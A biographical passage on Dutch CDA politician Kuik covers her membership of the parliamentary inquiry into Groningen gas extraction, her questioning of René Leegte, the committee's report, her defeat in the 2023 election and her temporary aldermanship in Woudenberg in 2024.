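The inquiry committee began work on 9 February 2021. Everyone has to cooperate when such a committee demands documents or information, as the Tweede Kamer noted in *Vorderingen parlementaire enquêtecommissie aardgaswinning Groningen*. The committee sent demands to 47 organisations and received 631,500 digital documents and ten metres of paper. Before the public hearings, it spoke privately with 124 people, for just over two hours each on average, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Cijfers en achtergrondinformatie* (2022).

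Joost van Roost, a non-executive director of ExxonMobil's Dutch subsidiary Esso, refused to testify publicly to the gas inquiry. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Schema openbare verhoren* (2022), the law did not oblige him to appear because he was Belgian.

The hearings took seven weeks, one in the summer of 2022 and six between 29 August and 14 October. Residents, scientists, regulators, civil servants, oil executives and politicians testified. Prime minister Mark Rutte and Shell's chief executive, Ben van Beurden, appeared in the last week. The Speaker later said that 68 people had been heard, while Hagoort counted 69 in *Er had nog steeds kostbaar gas uit de Groningse bodem kunnen komen*. Former minister Henk Kamp testified twice, which may explain the difference.

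### Kuik's leave and the Presidium

In January 2022, the Staatscourant notice *Benoeming leden Parlementaire enquêtecommissie aardgaswinning Groningen* (2022) named Kuik as one of the committee's seven members. Only Van der Lee, Stieneke van der Graaf of the ChristenUnie and Peter Kwint of the SP had also served on the preparatory committee.

Kuik was on maternity leave from 3 May to 22 August 2022, and Evert Jan Slootweg took her seat in the Kamer during that time. In June, Van der Lee (2022) still counted her among the members of the inquiry committee in *Spreektekst voorzitter van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie aardgaswinning Groningen*, but announced that she would miss the first week of hearings. That week the committee heard twelve people, including residents and scientists who had studied the link between gas extraction and earthquakes in the 1990s.

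As expected, she is not on the attendance list for the first hearing, on 27 June. But the Tweede Kamer listed her as present on 1 July, when she was still on leave. This is probably a mistake in an uncorrected transcript, although she may have come in for the day.

She was back by 31 August, when the Tweede Kamer recorded her at a hearing, and she attended hearings on at least seven more days up to 12 October. She was there both times Kamp testified. He was minister of economic affairs from 2012 to 2017, when the government had to decide how far to cut gas production.

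Kuik had joined the Presidium in April 2021, but on 19 October 2022 the Speaker told the Tweede Kamer that she was appointing Kuik to a vacancy there. Kuik's leave is the most likely reason for this second appointment. Her CDA colleague René Peters also served on the Presidium at some point, so he may have filled in for her.

### The questions to René Leegte

At a hearing on 13 September 2022, Kuik and Van der Graaf questioned René Leegte, who had been the VVD's spokesman on Groningen gas from 2010 to 2015. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2022) records that Van der Graaf asked him about the months after the Huizinge earthquake, and Kuik then asked about the events of January 2013.

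That month the mining regulator, Staatstoezicht op de Mijnen (SodM), advised cutting production as fast as realistically possible. Kamp decided to commission research first. Kuik asked Leegte what he had thought of that decision. He said he had understood it, because he was no seismologist and the experts disagreed. They accepted that earthquakes had become more frequent, that one above magnitude 3.9 was possible and that nobody could name a maximum, but they rejected SodM's other conclusions, including the need for a rapid cut.

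Kuik pointed out that the advice came from the regulator and concerned people's safety. Leegte answered that SodM had never done its own earthquake research before. He had also feared that a small cut would make politicians think they had solved the problem, and that the earthquakes would return a few years later.

She then put SodM's argument to him that cutting production first would give time to find out what was needed. Leegte said nobody knew whether this was true. But when she asked whether the link between extraction and earthquakes had been clear, he agreed at once, compared it to getting wet in the rain, and said people had known about it for 45 years. According to Van der Lee, however, scientists only confirmed the link in 1993. Still, Leegte's answer weakened his case for waiting, since he accepted the cause of the danger and was unsure only about how much a cut would help.

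Kuik also asked whether the coalition had settled the matter in advance. Leegte said he had learned of Kamp's decision from the letter to the Kamer and had not coordinated his position with the PvdA, the VVD's coalition partner. He did not know whether his party leader had discussed it with the minister.

### The report

The committee presented its report, *Groningers boven gas* ("Groningers before gas"), on 24 February 2023 in Zeerijp, a village in the earthquake area. It concluded that those in charge had systematically ignored the interests of the people of Groningen. It also found that the government had breached its duty of care and that there had been an unprecedented failure of the whole system, both public and private.

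One of its most important discoveries concerned the research that Kamp had ordered instead of a cut. Dutch boilers and cookers run on Groningen gas, which contains less energy than most imported gas. Adding nitrogen to the richer gas makes it suitable for them. A few months after Huizinge, a small group of insiders already knew that the Netherlands could produce 20 billion cubic metres of suitable gas a year this way and extract that much less from Groningen. Instead, extraction rose to 54 billion cubic metres in 2013, which Van der Lee called a record. Replacing 20 billion of that would have cut extraction by 37%.

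Kamp's officials did not fully inform him of this, and he did not get the information out of them. The committee called this a serious and culpable failing. As a result, the Kamer had debated production in 2013 on false premises. Leegte, for instance, had weighed SodM's advice against the security of the gas supply without knowing how much room there was to cut production. The committee concluded that the government should have immediately cut production to the lowest realistic level as a precaution.

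Money influenced later decisions too. Kamp had wanted to cap 2014 extraction at 40 billion cubic metres, but the cabinet chose 42.5 billion when the budget was under pressure. In 2018 the government decided to end extraction, mainly for safety but also because it hoped fewer houses would need strengthening.

Some members of the Kamer found the committee too mild. Henk Nijboer of the PvdA felt deceived, saying that Kamp had claimed for years that hospitals and care homes would lose their gas. Van der Lee replied that the committee had established and judged the facts, but that political consequences were for the Kamer to decide. This division of labour was sensible, because a committee with members from seven parties could hardly have agreed on whether a minister should have resigned, particularly as two of those parties had governed together under Rutte at the time.

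In *De vergeten voordelen van Groningen gas*, the energy experts Van den Beukel and Van Geuns called the committee selective because its hearings had not covered the benefits of the gas. Van der Lee did tell the Kamer that the gas had brought the treasury €363 billion and the companies €66 billion in profit. But the committee's assignment was to examine how extraction had gone wrong, so it never weighed the benefits against the damage in detail. The two experts agreed with the committee on a central point, that NAM and the government had ignored the growing earthquake problem for too long.

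Van der Lee said the committee's members had settled every point by discussion and had never needed a vote, so it isn't possible to say which conclusions Kuik influenced most. Kuik stayed on the committee to the end. The Speaker welcomed her and all the other members to the Tweede Kamer for the debate on 12 April 2023, and again the next day. After that, the committee only had to wait for the Kamer to vote on the motions and discharge it.

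Jesse Klaver, the leader of GroenLinks, later told the Tweede Kamer that the members had shut themselves away for two years and dropped all their other work. This was not quite true of Kuik, who had kept asking about prostitution policy and signed the motion on encrypted messages a week after the April debate.

On 7 June 2023 a member of the Tweede Kamer asked Rutte how this system failure differed from the childcare benefits scandal, over which his previous cabinet had resigned. Rutte said he weighed the two cases differently, and he did not resign. A month later his cabinet fell over asylum policy, and its fall brought the next election forward to 22 November 2023.

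### Defeat in 2023

The CDA put Kuik tenth on its list and won five seats. She received 1,980 votes, below the preference threshold of about 17,400.

| Election | Place on list | Votes for Kuik | Share of CDA voters who chose her | CDA seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | 15,906 | 1 in 82 | 19 |
| 2021 | 3 | 32,945 | 1 in 30 | 15 |
| 2023 | 10 | 1,980 | 1 in 175 | 5 |

The CDA had lost much of its support to politicians who had once won votes for it. Pieter Omtzigt left the party in June 2021 after the press published his memo about how colleagues had treated him. In August 2023 he founded his own party, New Social Contract, which won 20 seats three months later. Mona Keijzer stood for the farmers' party BBB, which grew from one seat to seven. The CDA had also governed with Rutte since 2017 and shared the blame for his cabinets' failures. Its leader, Henri Bontenbal, had taken over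 only in August and was still little known.

Kuik lost 88% of her votes between 2017 and 2023, compared with about 73% for the CDA as a whole, although she stood one place higher on the list. Omtzigt's party and BBB did well in the north and east, so they probably took many of the regional voters who had once backed her. Two years in the inquiry may also have made her less visible on her own subjects.

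At the farewell sitting on 5 December, Speaker Vera Bergkamp addressed each of the roughly 80 departing members. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid van de Kamer in oude samenstelling* (2023), she praised Kuik for standing up for victims of the drug trade, human trafficking and forced prostitution, and for wanting people to treat each other with more empathy. She said Kuik had built a bridge to the people of Groningen through the inquiry, thanked her for her work in the Presidium, and joked that having a partner from D66 had perhaps helped her understand coalitions. Van der Graaf, Kwint and Hülya Kat of D66, who had also been members of the gas inquiry, left the same day.

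Kuik became a Knight of the Order of Orange-Nassau the same day. Departing members often receive this royal honour, so it reflects her length of service more than any particular achievement.

### Woudenberg

In May 2024 Kuik returned to local politics as a temporary alderman in Woudenberg, a small municipality in the province of Utrecht. She stood in for an alderman on maternity leave, as Slootweg had once done for her in the Kamer, and stayed until September. Slootweg had also become an alderman, in West Maas en Waal.

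Kuik probably replaced Daphne Boeve-de Kruif, the CDA's alderman in Woudenberg, and took over at least some of her subjects. Boeve-de Kruif wrote in a column in the local party's newsletter that she had been working on flood prevention and on making the village greener. In the following months she expected to work on a roundabout, campaigns to get residents to separate their waste, a policy on shared transport and a study of which sports facilities Woudenberg would need. These municipal matters were very different from the criminal law and human trafficking Kuik had worked on in The Hague.

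The public record of her career ends with her departure from Woudenberg in September 2024, with no confirmed later post up to December 2026.
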